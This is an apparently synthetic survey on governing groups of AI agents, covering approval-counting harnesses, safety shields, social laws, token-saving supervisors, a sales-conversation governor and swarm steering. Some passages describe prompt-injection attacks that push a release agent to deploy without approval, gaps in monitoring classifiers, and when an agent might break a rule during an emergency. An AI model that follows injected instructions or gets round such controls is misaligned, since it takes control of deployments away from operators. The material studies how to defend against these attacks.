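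In many systems, an approval is a flag. The software checks that the flag is set and leaves it set, so an agent can use one approval to deploy twice. In the harness, an approval is a mark that a deployment uses up. At any time,

unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − deployments

A place cannot hold fewer than zero marks, so deployments can never outnumber approvals. This holds for any number of approvals, whereas a finite automaton can count only up to a limit its designer sets in advance. Each mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the approved file, which prevents an agent from using the approval of one patch to deploy another.

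The same device works for a group. In the laboratory, a place with 100 marks could represent the day's processor-hours. Every hour would use up one mark, whichever agent ran the job, and C's request for 35 hours would fail if only 25 marks were left. Similarly, two agents cannot hold the same lock, because the first takes its only mark. The harness has to process requests one at a time, because otherwise two agents could both pass the check before either had taken the mark. The harness is therefore a central governor, unlike the controllers that Minsky and Ungureanu place beside each agent.

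The harness checks marks and states, so the wording of a request does not affect those checks. This helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Gu and Zhu simulated such attacks on the release agent. A script proposed the correct next step most of the time, but an injected instruction made it request immediate deployment with a probability they varied from 0 to 50 per cent. It also proposed a legitimate step too early 15 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 runs at each setting, the harness allowed no deployment without approval and completed every task. It also refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per run.

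For comparison, they simulated a classifier that detects malicious requests but misses 10 or 30 per cent of them. It reduced unauthorised deployments but did not eliminate them. Even with no attacks, about 15 per cent of runs under the classifier ended in an unauthorised deployment, because the script sometimes attempted to deploy before requesting a review. Those attempts weren't malicious, so the classifier didn't block them.

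The harness was certain to score perfectly, because a deployment needs an approval mark and none was present. The simulation therefore illustrates the rule more than it tests it. It also used a script instead of a language model. A real model might abandon the task after a refusal, which the script never did. The attack tested only the check on marks. The supervisor matters for attacks in which the agent has all the marks it needs, such as an order to publish a staged version during a freeze.

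The harness can still carry out a harmful request that passes all four checks. For example, if a reviewer approves a patch with a hidden backdoor, the harness will deploy it. The guarantee holds only if the net matches the real system and agents cannot bypass the harness.

At run time the supervisor only has to look up the current state in a table. Most of the computation goes into building that table in advance, which may require examining every joint state of the group. In Ramadge and Wonham's example, the two users of a single resource have nine joint states. Ten such users would have 59,049, and twenty about 3.5 billion. A method that is easy to apply to one release agent can therefore be impractical for a large group.

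### Shields for agents that learn together

Researchers have studied this problem most directly in reinforcement learning, where agents try actions and repeat those that earn rewards. These agents will also try harmful actions during training unless something stops them. A shield checks each action before it takes effect and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one, whereas the harness returns an error and lets the agent try again.

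ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) built shields for groups of agents in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their central shield treats the actions that all the agents choose at one moment as a single joint action. They calculate it by solving a game between the shield and the environment. The solution gives the set of states from which the shield can always keep the group safe, which plays the same role as the states that survive pruning. The calculation needs only a rough model of the environment, which for two robots in a corridor can be just the distance between them.

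Suppose a blue robot stays in its square while an orange robot beside it tries to move into that square. The shield changes the orange robot's action to "stay" and gives that robot a small penalty so that it learns to avoid the move. The shield intervenes only when a joint action is unsafe, and it changes the actions of as few agents as possible.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the shields on four grid maps, each with two agents that had to reach their own targets without colliding. The agents used CQ-learning, in which each one acts independently unless it detects a conflict with another. After 1,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents still collided on every map, averaging between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions, while the shielded agents had none. The table shows the average number of steps the agents needed to reach their targets. The last column is for factored shielding, a second design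 in which several smaller shields each cover part of the map.

| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

The central shield made the agents faster on three maps and slower on one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that the shield can help because unsafe actions may destabilise learning. With a simpler learning method, larger collision penalties used instead of the shield did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two of the maps the agents avoided the risk by giving up on reaching their targets.

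The central shield has the same scaling problem as the supervisor. Each agent on these maps has five possible actions, so two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have almost ten million. The number of joint positions grows similarly. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on these maps.

Factored shields reduce the problem by dividing the territory. On the grid maps, each shield covers the agents in a three-by-three block of squares. To cross a border, an agent needs permission from the shields on both sides. If the shield on the far side blocks entry, the agent stays where it is. These crossings can cause delays, and on all four maps the agents took longer with factored shields than with a central one.

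The factored design did prevent all collisions among four agents in a separate navigation task. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times on average in one layout and 14,419 times in another. However, the unshielded agents earned higher rewards in the second layout, so the claim that shielding does not compromise learning is a little too strong.

### Dividing a group's rule among its members

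Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that dividing the territory helps less if many agents crowd into the same area. They propose giving each agent its own shield, which uses only what that agent can observe and does not communicate with the others. This is difficult because one agent's safety often depends on another's behaviour.

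Their first example is a line of ten cars. The environment controls the front car and agents control the other nine. Each agent has to keep the distance to the car ahead above 0 and below 200 metres, and once a second it chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. A shield for a car in the middle cannot guarantee a safe distance on its own. The car behind might hit it, and a collision forces both cars to stop, so the middle car can no longer control its distance to the car ahead.

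Brorholt and colleagues solve this by designing each shield on the assumption that the car behind will not crash into the shielded car, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The rearmost car's shield needs no such assumption, so the guarantees build up from the back of the line to the front. This order prevents circular reasoning. If two shields each relied on the other car to brake, both cars might fail to brake.

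Calculating a separate shield for each agent saves a great deal of computing time. For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, Brorholt and colleagues stopped calculating a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. They then made the problem smaller by lowering the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres. The central shield then took 78 minutes to calculate, compared with three seconds for the separate shields. With the full distance, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents in the ten-car line could use a copy of it. Adding more cars would require no further calculation, but only because the cars are all alike.

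The shielded cars never broke the safety rule in the evaluation, but shielding did not guarantee good driving. Driving was scored by the total distance between cars, with lower scores being better. A single policy that learned to control all nine cars at once did little better than random driving, which scored 71,871. Training the agents one after another brought the score down to 26,435. The best unshielded policy, from a widely used method called MAPPO, reached 16,854 by keeping the cars very close together, at the risk of a crash. Other MAPPO runs did far worse, mostly because of penalties for unsafe behaviour. These figures do not isolate the effect of the shields, because the shielded and unshielded agents also learned by different methods.

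The second example is a chemical plant with ten production units, each with a storage tank. Each unit can open or close three inflows, which gives the plant more than a billion joint actions. Computing a central shield was infeasible, but the separate shields took less than a second to compute. With sequential training under these shields, materials cost 172, compared with 291 under the best MAPPO policy, though the learning methods again differed.

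Brorholt and colleagues had to make the plant's safety rule stricter to divide it among separate shields. The original rule says that no tank may overflow and that the two tanks that supply consumers must never run empty. One of those two units cannot guarantee this by itself, because its only outside supplier cannot always keep up with demand. The separate shields therefore require every tank in the plant to stay above empty, so that each unit can rely on the ones that feed it. This prevents the plant from letting a tank further up the line run dry when demand is low, which a central governor could allow. The researchers also had to find this division by hand, which they describe as an art.

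## What do constraints cost in autonomy and usefulness?

When Brorholt and colleagues tightened the safety rule for their chemical plant, the production units lost some freedom, and the plant may also have become less efficient. These losses are separate, and limiting the agents' options can even help the group achieve more.

*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two robots in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. Each earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the other's corner, and can travel through either the north-east or the south-west square. If both enter the same square, they collide and earn nothing. With free movement, neither robot can guarantee itself more than 0, because the other may always pick the same route. A rule that permits only clockwise moves sends them through different squares.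 The rule cuts a robot's possible moves in every square from two to one, but raises the reward it can guarantee itself from 0 to 1, the maximum.

The figure of 0 is a worst case. If each robot picked a route at random, they would collide half the time and earn 0.5 each on average, so the rule would still double their reward. Counting moves is also a rough measure of autonomy, since a governor can narrow an agent's choices by persuasion without banning any moves.

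### Laws that leave every goal within reach

The clockwise rule is a social law, a restriction on all agents that a designer fixes in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, asked how a designer can find such laws. They describe two extremes. In one, a single programmer writes the code for every robot, which leaves nobody else any freedom. In the other, everyone programs their own robot as they like, and the robots negotiate or call on a central controller whenever they get in each other's way. A project at Stanford planned to fill a building with about 100 robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could control them all, and without rules the robots might have had to negotiate at every step. Under a social law, each programmer gives up some plans, such as driving on the left, and can assume that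 the others have done the same.

The law must prevent conflict and still leave every agent able to reach its goals. Researchers call such a law useful. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, define the term exactly for two agents, each with a set of strategies, some of which the law bans. The law is useful if it meets three conditions:

- For every goal that agent 1 may have, it has a permitted strategy that achieves the goal whatever permitted strategy agent 2 follows.
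- The same is true of agent 2 and its goals.
- Every pair of permitted strategies satisfies the safety goals, such as avoiding collisions.

An extra ban can make a law useful or stop it from being useful. A ban on agent 2 makes agent 1's condition easier to meet, because agent 1's strategy has to work against fewer alternatives, but it also leaves agent 2 with fewer strategies for meeting its own condition. On the small grid, keeping one robot out of the south-west square makes that square safe for the other, but a second ban could leave the excluded robot with no route.

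Shoham and Tennenholtz's test case is a warehouse on a square grid. If the robots cannot sense one another, one safe law keeps them all moving along a single loop through every square. They never collide because they all advance together, but the law leaves them no choice of moves, and a robot may have to travel almost the whole loop to reach the square behind it. On a 10-by-10 grid, a random destination is on average about 50 steps away along the loop and about 7 by the shortest path.

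If each robot can sense others one square away, a looser law is possible. Under this law, a coarse network of one-way streets covers the grid, with neighboring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first has priority. A more complicated rule covers movement inside the blocks between the streets. The robots can choose their own routes, and Shoham and Tennenholtz report that these can be close to the shortest. This law gives the robots more autonomy and makes them more useful than the first law does, but it requires better sensors.

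Human designers wrote both of these laws. A computer could also search for a useful law, given a description of the agents' abilities and possible goals, but Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this problem is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method always finds one without the computing time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Trying every law is impractical even for a robot with four moves in each of 25 squares, because a law could ban or permit each of the 100 moves, which makes about 10³⁰ possible laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify restrictions that make the problem manageable, so automatic design may still be possible in some warehouses.

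### Minimal laws

A system may have many useful laws, and some restrict the agents more than others. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz illustrate this with automated vehicles on a ring of stations. At each step, a vehicle can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay where it is, and it can see two stations in each direction. A law that makes every vehicle always move clockwise is useful, since no vehicles collide and each reaches any station within one lap.

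That law is stricter than it needs to be. For example, it could let a vehicle stand still whenever the station behind it is empty, because nothing could hit the vehicle during that step. The vehicle would have to move on once another pulled up behind it, so it could not block anyone. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law minimal if lifting any one or more of its bans would make it no longer useful.

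Minimality is a standard of autonomy. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also consider an economic standard, under which the best law is the one that brings its designer the most utility. They prefer minimality so that agents can adapt when their goals or surroundings change, though they accept that some systems have little need for this flexibility. They also consider how simple a law is to follow. The clockwise law requires no sensors, for instance, while the looser version requires each vehicle to look behind it. Finding a minimal law can be difficult too, because relaxing a given law is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

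Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, use "useful" in another sense: a law is useful if the forbidden outcomes never occur when everyone obeys it, whether or not the agents can still reach their goals. In their example, three factories must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. A useful law must therefore ban at least one factory from dumping on each day.

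There are 27 laws that ban exactly one factory on each day. Three ban the same factory every day, so it can never dump its waste. These are useful by Shi and Naumov's definition but not by Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's. The other 24 are useful and minimal in both senses, but they differ in how equally they treat the factories. One bans X on day 1, Y on day 2 and Z on day 3, which leaves each factory two days to dump. Another bans X on days 1 and 2 and Y on day 3, which leaves X one day, Y two and Z all three. Both are minimal, so minimality cannot be used to choose between them.

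Finding the law with the fewest bans is hard in larger cases, even if each agent acts only once. Shi and Naumov show that this is equivalent to the well-known problem of choosing the fewest items so that every set on a list contains at least one of them. Here the items are actions and the sets are forbidden outcomes. Fast approximate methods exist. A very simple one repeatedly picks a forbidden outcome that the law does not yet prevent and bans every action in it. With three agents, this method bans at most three times as many actions as necessary. For the river, however, it would ban all nine dumping actions and shut down the factories. The designer could then remove unnecessary bans one at a time, but removing those on X first and then those on Y would leave a law that bans Z every day.

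Shi and Naumov also propose a weaker requirement that allows laws with even fewer bans. They call a law gap-free if, whenever a forbidden outcome occurs, at least one agent is responsible for it. An agent is responsible if it broke the law, or if everyone obeyed and it could have prevented the outcome on its own. The table shows how this applies to the river.

| Banned dumping | Are the fish safe if all obey? | Who is responsible if the fish die? |
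|---|---|---|
| X on day 1, Y on day 2, Z on day 3 | Yes | The factory that broke the law |
| X on day 1, Y on day 2 | No | X on day 1, Y on day 2, Z on day 3 |
| X on day 1 | No | X on day 1, Y and Z on day 2 or 3 |
| None | No | Nobody |

Under the law with a single ban, Y and Z can each protect the fish by dumping on day 1, whatever the other does, because X may not dump then. The factories are also free to agree on a better schedule as their production changes.

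Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* gives an everyday example of such an agreement. A husband and wife both need their only car to get to work, so he drives her to her workplace and then continues to his own. A law that gave them the car on alternate days would prevent the conflict but rule out this solution. However, negotiation may fail, and a gap-free law would then identify who was responsible for the fish dying but would not have prevented their deaths.

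### What each agent can count on

Fernandez and colleagues compare laws by each agent's worst-case expected reward if every agent obeys the law and plans as if it were alone. Counting the bans in each law cannot show whether a looser law is worth its risks.

The guaranteed utility, E, is the reward an agent would expect if it followed its best plan while all the others stuck to a default behaviour, usually doing nothing. The name is misleading, as Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge, because other agents may interfere and leave it with less. The robustness, α, measures how much of E survives that interference. To find it, they first work out every plan that would be best for each agent if it were alone. Then they look for the combination of these plans that is worst for agent i, and call agent i's expected reward under that combination Fᵢ. The robustness of the whole system is

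α = the smallest value of Fᵢ / Eᵢ over all agents

If all agents obey the law and follow plans of this kind, each can count on at least α × E. The definition requires positive rewards, but a similar one works for costs.

Fernandez and colleagues give a speed limit of 10 miles an hour for self-driving vehicles as an example of a law with high robustness and low guaranteed utility. The invented figures below compare this limit with two alternatives.

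| Law (invented figures) | α | E | α × E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 miles an hour | 0.98 | 20 | 19.6 |
| Limit of 30 miles an hour | 0.7 | 50 | 35 |
| No limit | 0.2 | 60 | 12 |

The strictest law is the most robust, but it makes vehicles slow, so they earn little. Without a limit, a vehicle would earn the most if it were alone on the road, but on a shared road it would lose most of those earnings to interference from other vehicles. The middle law guarantees each vehicle the highest minimum earnings.

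Fernandez and colleagues calculated the effect of a similar law for two simulated robots on grids two squares wide and of various lengths. A fast move cost 1 but sometimes took the robot to the wrong square, while a slow move cost 2 and always succeeded. A collision cost 100. They required both robots to move slowly and compared the costs when fast moves succeeded 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

The slow rule helped when the robots travelled in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes but made no difference when they travelled in the same direction. When the robots had to swap corners while moving clockwise, the slow rule helped on short grids and hurt on long ones. Without the clockwise rule, it only hurt, because the robots could still choose conflicting routes. These are toy environments, but they show that the value of a constraint can depend on which other constraints are in place.

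α × E has three limits as a measure of usefulness. It is a floor, so a law with a lower floor may still do better on average. Different agents may also prefer different laws, and Fernandez and colleagues leave the designer to balance the agents' interests. And α and E depend only on the agents' own rewards, so a law that let the German petrol stations keep their prices high could score well for every station while leaving customers worse off.

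### When refused agents try again

In classical control theory, a forbidden event does not occur. A language-model agent instead receives an error message and may propose the same action again, and each attempt requires another call to the model, which adds time and expense. Gu and Zhu therefore measure a supervisor's intrusiveness, meaning how much it hinders the agent, by the expected number of refusals or calls before the task ends. They prove that the maximally permissive supervisor, which refuses an action only if safety or the ability to finish the task requires it, can be far more intrusive than a stricter one.

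In their example, an agent can go straight to its goal or pass through a side room. The room is safe, but from there the agent can either continue to the goal or cause a fault. At the start, the agent proposes the room with probability a and the direct route otherwise. In the room, it proposes the faulty action with probability b and the exit otherwise. The permissive supervisor lets the agent into the room and refuses only the fault. The stricter supervisor never lets it in. Both are safe, and the agent can finish under either. The expected numbers of calls are

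permissive: 1 + a / (1 − b)

strict: 1 / (1 − a)

Under the permissive supervisor, the agent's first call always succeeds. With probability a, the agent then enters the room, where it needs 1 / (1 − b) calls on average to propose the exit. Under the strict supervisor, the agent keeps choosing at the start until it picks the direct route. The table gives the results for a = 0.5, where the agent is equally likely to propose either route.

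| Chance of proposing the fault (b) | Calls, permissive | Calls, strict | Refusals, permissive | Refusals, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 2 | 49.5 | 1 |

As b approaches 1, the permissive supervisor's cost grows without limit, while the strict supervisor's stays the same. b might be close to 1 if an attacker had planted an instruction that made the agent keep requesting the faulty action.

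In practice, an operator would probably limit the number of calls, so an agent that reached the limit would fail its task instead of retrying forever. With a limit of 10 calls and b at 0.99, the agent would run out of calls in about 46 per cent of runs under the permissive supervisor, which gives it more freedom, and 0.1 per cent under the strict one.

Gu and Zhu use this result to refine the permissive supervisor. If intrusiveness is the number of calls, the refined supervisor also refuses any action that would increase the number of calls the agent still needs to finish. In the example, it closes the room when b is greater than a. The refined supervisor never permits anything the original refused, so it is just as safe.

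To build the refined supervisor, the designer needs to estimate how likely the agent is to propose each action in each state, and a bad estimate can slow the agent down. Suppose the agent proposes the room with probability a = 0.99 and the fault with probability b = 0.01. If the designer instead estimates a at 0.5 and b at 0.99, the refined supervisor closes the room. The agent then needs 100 calls on average, compared with 2 under the permissive supervisor, though the mistake does not endanger anyone.

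The refinement can also set the order of work. The release agent has to run tests and a security scan, and the permissive supervisor allows either to come first. In one scenario, the agent tends to request deployment too early if it has run the tests but not the scan. Gu and Zhu calculate that if the probability of such a request is above 43/60, or about 72 per cent, the refined supervisor should require the scan first, so that the agent is never in the state that leads to the request. At 98 per cent, premature requests add about 24 refusals to a run under the permissive supervisor and about 1 under the refined one. If the agent is equally likely to make such requests after the tests or after the scan, changing the order has no benefit. The same calculation applies if two agents share the work and the supervisor has to choose which goes first.

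Gu and Zhu have proved that this effect can occur, but its size in practice is unknown. They assume that a refused agent chooses again with the same probabilities, but a real language model might learn from the refusal, repeat the same request every time or give up. Telling the agent which actions are permitted might prevent many retries. Gu and Zhu assume that the harness withholds this information because their measure of cost depends on it, and because an attacker could otherwise learn the rules at once.

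### When a rule ought to be broken

All these measures depend on the designer's model of the situation. If the model leaves out an emergency, neither α × E nor the number of refusals reflects the harm of obeying the rule during that emergency. For example, a device that caps a car's speed also slows a driver who is rushing someone to hospital. The same problem applies to any hard constraint, including one that a supervisor has calculated correctly.

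The release agent could face this problem when an incident freezes all releases and the patch waiting in the staging area is the one that would end the incident. The supervisor will not publish the patch, because the model forbids every release during a freeze. The harness ignores the wording of a request, so the agent cannot get an exception by explaining that the emergency is real.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz expect less restrictive laws to cope better with changes in the environment, so a minimal law should reduce the problem. But even a minimal law can contain a ban that does harm on a particular day. If Z may not dump on day 3, it has to wait even when its storage tank is about to burst, X and Y have no plans to dump, and the river could easily take the waste.

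Whether to make a rule unbreakable depends on how often agents would break it for good and bad reasons. Let p be the share of occasions on which breaking the rule is right, r the probability that the agent recognises such an occasion and acts on it, and G the resulting gain. On the other occasions, let q be the probability that the agent breaks the rule anyway and L the resulting loss. A hard constraint is then the better choice if

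(1 − p) × q × L > p × r × G

Suppose that one occasion in 1,000 is an emergency, the agent recognises 90 per cent of emergencies, and breaking the rule in those cases gains 1,000. A hard constraint then forgoes an average gain of 0.9 per occasion. If the agent would otherwise break the rule wrongly 1 per cent of the time and each wrongful violation loses 50, the constraint prevents an average loss of about 0.5, so it does more harm than good. If attackers can raise the rate of wrongful violations to 5 per cent, the constraint prevents an average loss of about 2.5 and is worth having. These figures are invented. In practice, the frequency of emergencies and the gain from breaking the rule are especially hard to estimate because emergencies are rare and varied.

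A designer can soften a hard constraint by letting a human override it. In Gu and Zhu's harness, for example, an on-call engineer could issue a single-use approval to publish a patch during a freeze. The agent still could not break the rule on its own. However, getting approval takes time, and the override works only if the engineer is available and judges the case correctly.

It is harder to make exceptions for emergencies in a group because the other agents rely on the rule. On the grid of four squares, a robot that turns anticlockwise, even for a good reason, will collide with the robot that is still moving clockwise. Fernandez and colleagues describe an earlier measure, called k-robustness, of how well a set of rules works when a certain number of agents ignore it. On this grid, the rule fails if one robot ignores it. An exception therefore also needs instructions for the agents that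 are not in an emergency. For example, traffic law lets an ambulance pass a red light and tells the other drivers to pull over.

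## Can a governor steer without forbidding anything?

A governor can change what agents do without forbidding any action, by giving them information. The laboratory does this when it posts a notice of the remaining processor-hours. Agent C could still submit its 35-hour job in an emergency, but it could also ignore the notice on an ordinary day, so a governor that only informs or advises cannot guarantee that the group stays within its budget.

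Language-model agents can be very sensitive to such information. *Integrated Design and Governance of Agentic AI Systems through Adaptive Information Modulation* (2024) reports tests in which an agent read a record of earlier moves, then chose whether to cooperate with an opponent. It always cooperated if both players had cooperated before, and always defected if only one had. If both had defected, it cooperated 49 per cent of the time. Even after mutual cooperation, it could cooperate much less often if its prompt described cooperation as rare in the wider network. Whoever controls that description can therefore change the agent's choice without forbidding any move.

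### A supervisor that edits what agents read

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SupervisorAgent, a governor for groups of language-model agents that works mostly in this way. It aims to reduce mistakes and save tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes and that providers charge for. A filter that uses simple rules rather than a language model watches the agents' exchanges with one another, their tools and their memories. When the filter flags an exchange, a language model reads the task and the agent's recent steps and decides how to respond.

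Three things trigger the filter:

- An explicit error, such as a program that fails to run.
- Inefficient behaviour, such as paging through a long document screen by screen when a search would be faster.
- A very long observation, such as the raw code of a web page.

The supervisor can approve what the agent is doing, add a short hint to what the agent reads, replace that text with a corrected or shorter version, or send a separate agent to check the facts or debug a program. Its options depend on what triggered the intervention. After an error, it can do anything except approve. For inefficient behaviour, it can only approve or give a hint, because a repetitive method is sometimes the best one available. For a long observation, it can only replace the text.

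Lin and colleagues tested the supervisor on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that require web searches, calculations and other steps. All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The table compares Smolagent, an existing group of agents, with and without the supervisor. The token counts include the supervisor's tokens, which averaged about 15 per cent of the total.

| GAIA tasks | Accuracy, unsupervised | Accuracy, supervised | Tokens per task, unsupervised | Tokens per task, supervised |
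|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 62.26% | 62.26% | 299,000 | 258,000 |
| Level 2 | 53.49% | 51.16% | 620,000 | 405,000 |
| Level 3 (hardest) | 19.23% | 26.92% | 691,000 | 489,000 |
| All | 50.91% | 50.91% | 528,000 | 371,000 |

The supervisor cut average token use by 29.68 per cent without changing average accuracy. The supervised group solved two fewer of the 86 level 2 tasks in GAIA's validation set and two more of the 26 level 3 tasks, but these differences are too small to interpret. The supervisor also made token use more predictable from task to task, but added as much as a minute and a half to each task.

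Lin and colleagues also switched off parts of the supervisor. When it no longer shortened long observations, the saving fell to about 16 per cent. The group solved 79 of the 165 tasks with error correction switched off and 80 with hints switched off, compared with 84 when it had no supervisor. These differences are small too, but they suggest that a supervisor that mainly shortens text may remove things the agents need. Lin and colleagues found that apparently useless page code and signs that a text had been cut off helped agents decide what to do next, and that removing too much of either could make them perform worse.

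The saving also depends on how wasteful the group already was. AWorld, a group with a different design, solved 60 per cent of the GAIA tasks using about 128,000 tokens per task, so a better design achieved more than supervising Smolagent did. On 30 especially token-heavy tasks, adding SupervisorAgent to AWorld raised the number solved from 7 to 11 but increased token use by about 45 per cent. Lin and colleagues report a 37 per cent saving here because they compare SupervisorAgent with AWorld's own checking agent, which uses more tokens.

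None of these results measures whether the group serves human goals. A group that wrote fraudulent invoices would score as well as one that wrote honest invoices, if it were as accurate and used as few tokens. SupervisorAgent has the parts of a governor, and they could perhaps watch for harmful plans, but the experiments are evidence only about efficiency.

The four interventions also affect autonomy differently, although none of them blocks an action. A hint leaves the original text in place, so the agent can compare the two and disagree. A replacement removes the original text, so if the supervisor deletes a crucial sentence, the agent still has all its options but no longer has the reason to choose the right one.

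### A governed sales conversation

A governor can also steer one agent by choosing how another agent talks to it. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) simulated a retirement-planning website where one language model played the site's agent and another played a visitor. The site agent tried to get the visitor to request a meeting with a financial advisor. The visitor played one of six characters, such as a bereaved relative or a sceptic worried about fees, and resisted as that character would.

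The governor has three main parts. The first is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option works best in which situation. It chooses whether to suggest a meeting, build trust, show calculations or offer a list of questions to ask. The second part uses the visitor's words to estimate what they want. The third is a feedback controller, like a car's cruise control. It compares the visitor's resistance with a target and responds to the current gap, the gap accumulated over earlier turns and the latest change in it. The accumulated term serves the same purpose as in Maxwell's true governor.

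Under the governor, 78.1 per cent of visitors requested a meeting and ended with low resistance, compared with 46.1 per cent when the site agent had only a written prompt. Part of this difference arises because the controller helps to produce the low scores that count as success. The visitor reports its resistance each turn on a scale from 1 to 5, and the controller limits which scores it can report. For example, if the last score was 3 and the permitted change is 1, the visitor can report only 2 or 3 when resistance has been falling, and only 3 or 4 when it has been rising or has stalled. This limit is a hard constraint on the visitor agent, and it could not be applied to a human visitor, who has no such score to restrict.

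Liss and colleagues also claim that the governing policy accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in outcomes and the environment for 3 per cent. Their analysis of 60,425 simulated visits compares only two factors, the version of the bandit and which of several "friction models" determined how resistance changed during a conversation. The 97 per cent is the bandit's share of the variance that these two factors explain. If together they explained, say, 10 per cent of all the variance in outcomes, the bandit would account for 9.7 per cent of the total.

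The visitor's character matters a great deal, but it is not one of the two factors. Without the governor, fewer than 1 per cent of the young "digital natives" requested a meeting, compared with more than 90 per cent of four other types of visitor. With the governor, the rates still ranged from about 64 per cent to over 90. On a broader measure of success, all the bandits scored between about 77 and 80 per cent, while the site agent with only a prompt scored 59.5. The 97 per cent therefore either mainly reflects the contrast with the ungoverned agent or is a large share of a small difference. It does not show that the governor matters more than the visitor's character.

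The governor did harm even by its own standard with bereaved visitors, whose rate of requesting a meeting fell from 90.1 to 65.6 per cent. Liss and colleagues explain that the ungoverned agent offered these visitors a human to talk to, while the bandit imposed a sales strategy when sympathy would have been enough.

The experiment also does not settle whose goals the governor serves. A meeting is valuable to the firm, but a visitor who says they would rather do their own research may be better off with a calculator and no meeting. Liss and colleagues recognise this difference but judge the governor mainly by meetings.

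### Steering a swarm by its centre

The governors described so far read individual messages. *On Steering Swarms* (Barel, Manor and Bruckstein, 2019) shows that an outsider can direct a group with far less information. The agents are identical, have no memory, compass or map, and do not communicate. Each senses its neighbours and follows a simple rule that keeps the swarm together. The outsider sees only the swarm's centre (the average of the agents' positions) and can send only one signal, "stop", which every agent receives.

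The method is easiest to understand with one agent that wanders at random. In each time step, it picks a random point within one unit of where it stands and walks towards it. If the step takes it even slightly in the desired direction, the outsider lets it finish. Otherwise the outsider shouts "stop" after a fraction μ of the step. The agent takes good and bad steps equally often, but the bad ones are shorter, so it drifts the right way. Its average progress per step is

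½ × (1 − μ) × (average progress in a good step)

If the agent's steps end at points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, a good step makes about 0.42 units of progress on average. If the outsider stops bad steps after a tenth of their length, the agent advances about 0.19 units per step on average without being told where to go.

For a swarm, the outsider watches the centre instead and stops all the agents whenever the centre moves the wrong way. In one of the systems that Barel and colleagues study, each agent moves towards the others and also takes a small random step. The average progress of the centre is then at least

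(1 − μ) / (16n)

where n is the number of agents. This guaranteed minimum halves when the swarm doubles in size, because random steps in different directions partly cancel out and the centre of a large swarm moves less. Without any random steps, the centre would stay where it was and the outsider would have nothing to steer. In a simulation with ten agents, the centre reached its goal in fewer than 1,600 steps. When the agents could sense only the direction of nearby neighbours, it took up to 9,000.

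This outsider never tells any agent which way to go, but the agents still lose a good deal of autonomy. The outsider interrupts about half of all steps, and each interruption also stops the agents that were going the right way. In the simulations, μ was 0.01, so an interrupted agent completed only 1 per cent of its planned step. The method also cannot protect individuals, since one agent can walk into danger while the group's centre moves as intended. It suits a swarm whose overall position matters and whose members can all be trusted to obey the signal.

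### How much influence can a swarm tolerate?

A swarm often has information that its operator lacks, so stronger steering can make it perform worse. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) tested this with simulated robots that choose a site the way honeybees choose a nest. Robots explore, return to a central hub and advertise the sites they have found. Others inspect those sites, and this repeats until the robots at the hub agree.

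The swarm sometimes needs help finding the best site. With 50 robots, it picked the best of 6 sites in 65 per cent of runs, but the best of 48 in only 39 per cent. In another environment, mediocre sites stood between the hub and the best ones. Robots turned back when they found one of these, and the success rate fell from 95 to 55 per cent. An operator with a map could tell the robots to look further.

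The operator steers by placing beacons. A weak beacon attracts 80 per cent of the exploring robots that come near it. A strong beacon does this too, and also draws some of the robots waiting at the hub. Those robots ignore any site outside its range. The weak beacon loses most of its effect as the robots move from exploring to inspecting sites, while the strong one keeps some influence until the swarm decides.

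Ashcraft and colleagues then simulated operators with bad information. When an operator kept promoting one site, strong beacons could make the swarm choose it however poor it was. With weak beacons, the swarm chose the best site more often despite the operator. In another test, the operator did not know that the best site was surrounded by traps that destroyed robots. The swarm lost at least 80 per cent of its robots with strong beacons but at most 21 per cent with weak ones, which left enough robots to choose a different site.

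Ashcraft and colleagues illustrate their theory with a curve on which performance rises with the operator's influence, reaches a "sweet spot" and then falls. The curve is not drawn from measurements, and comparing two kinds of beacon cannot show where performance begins to drop. The right amount of influence also depends on how much the operator knows, so an operator with an accurate map of the traps should have more influence than one without it.

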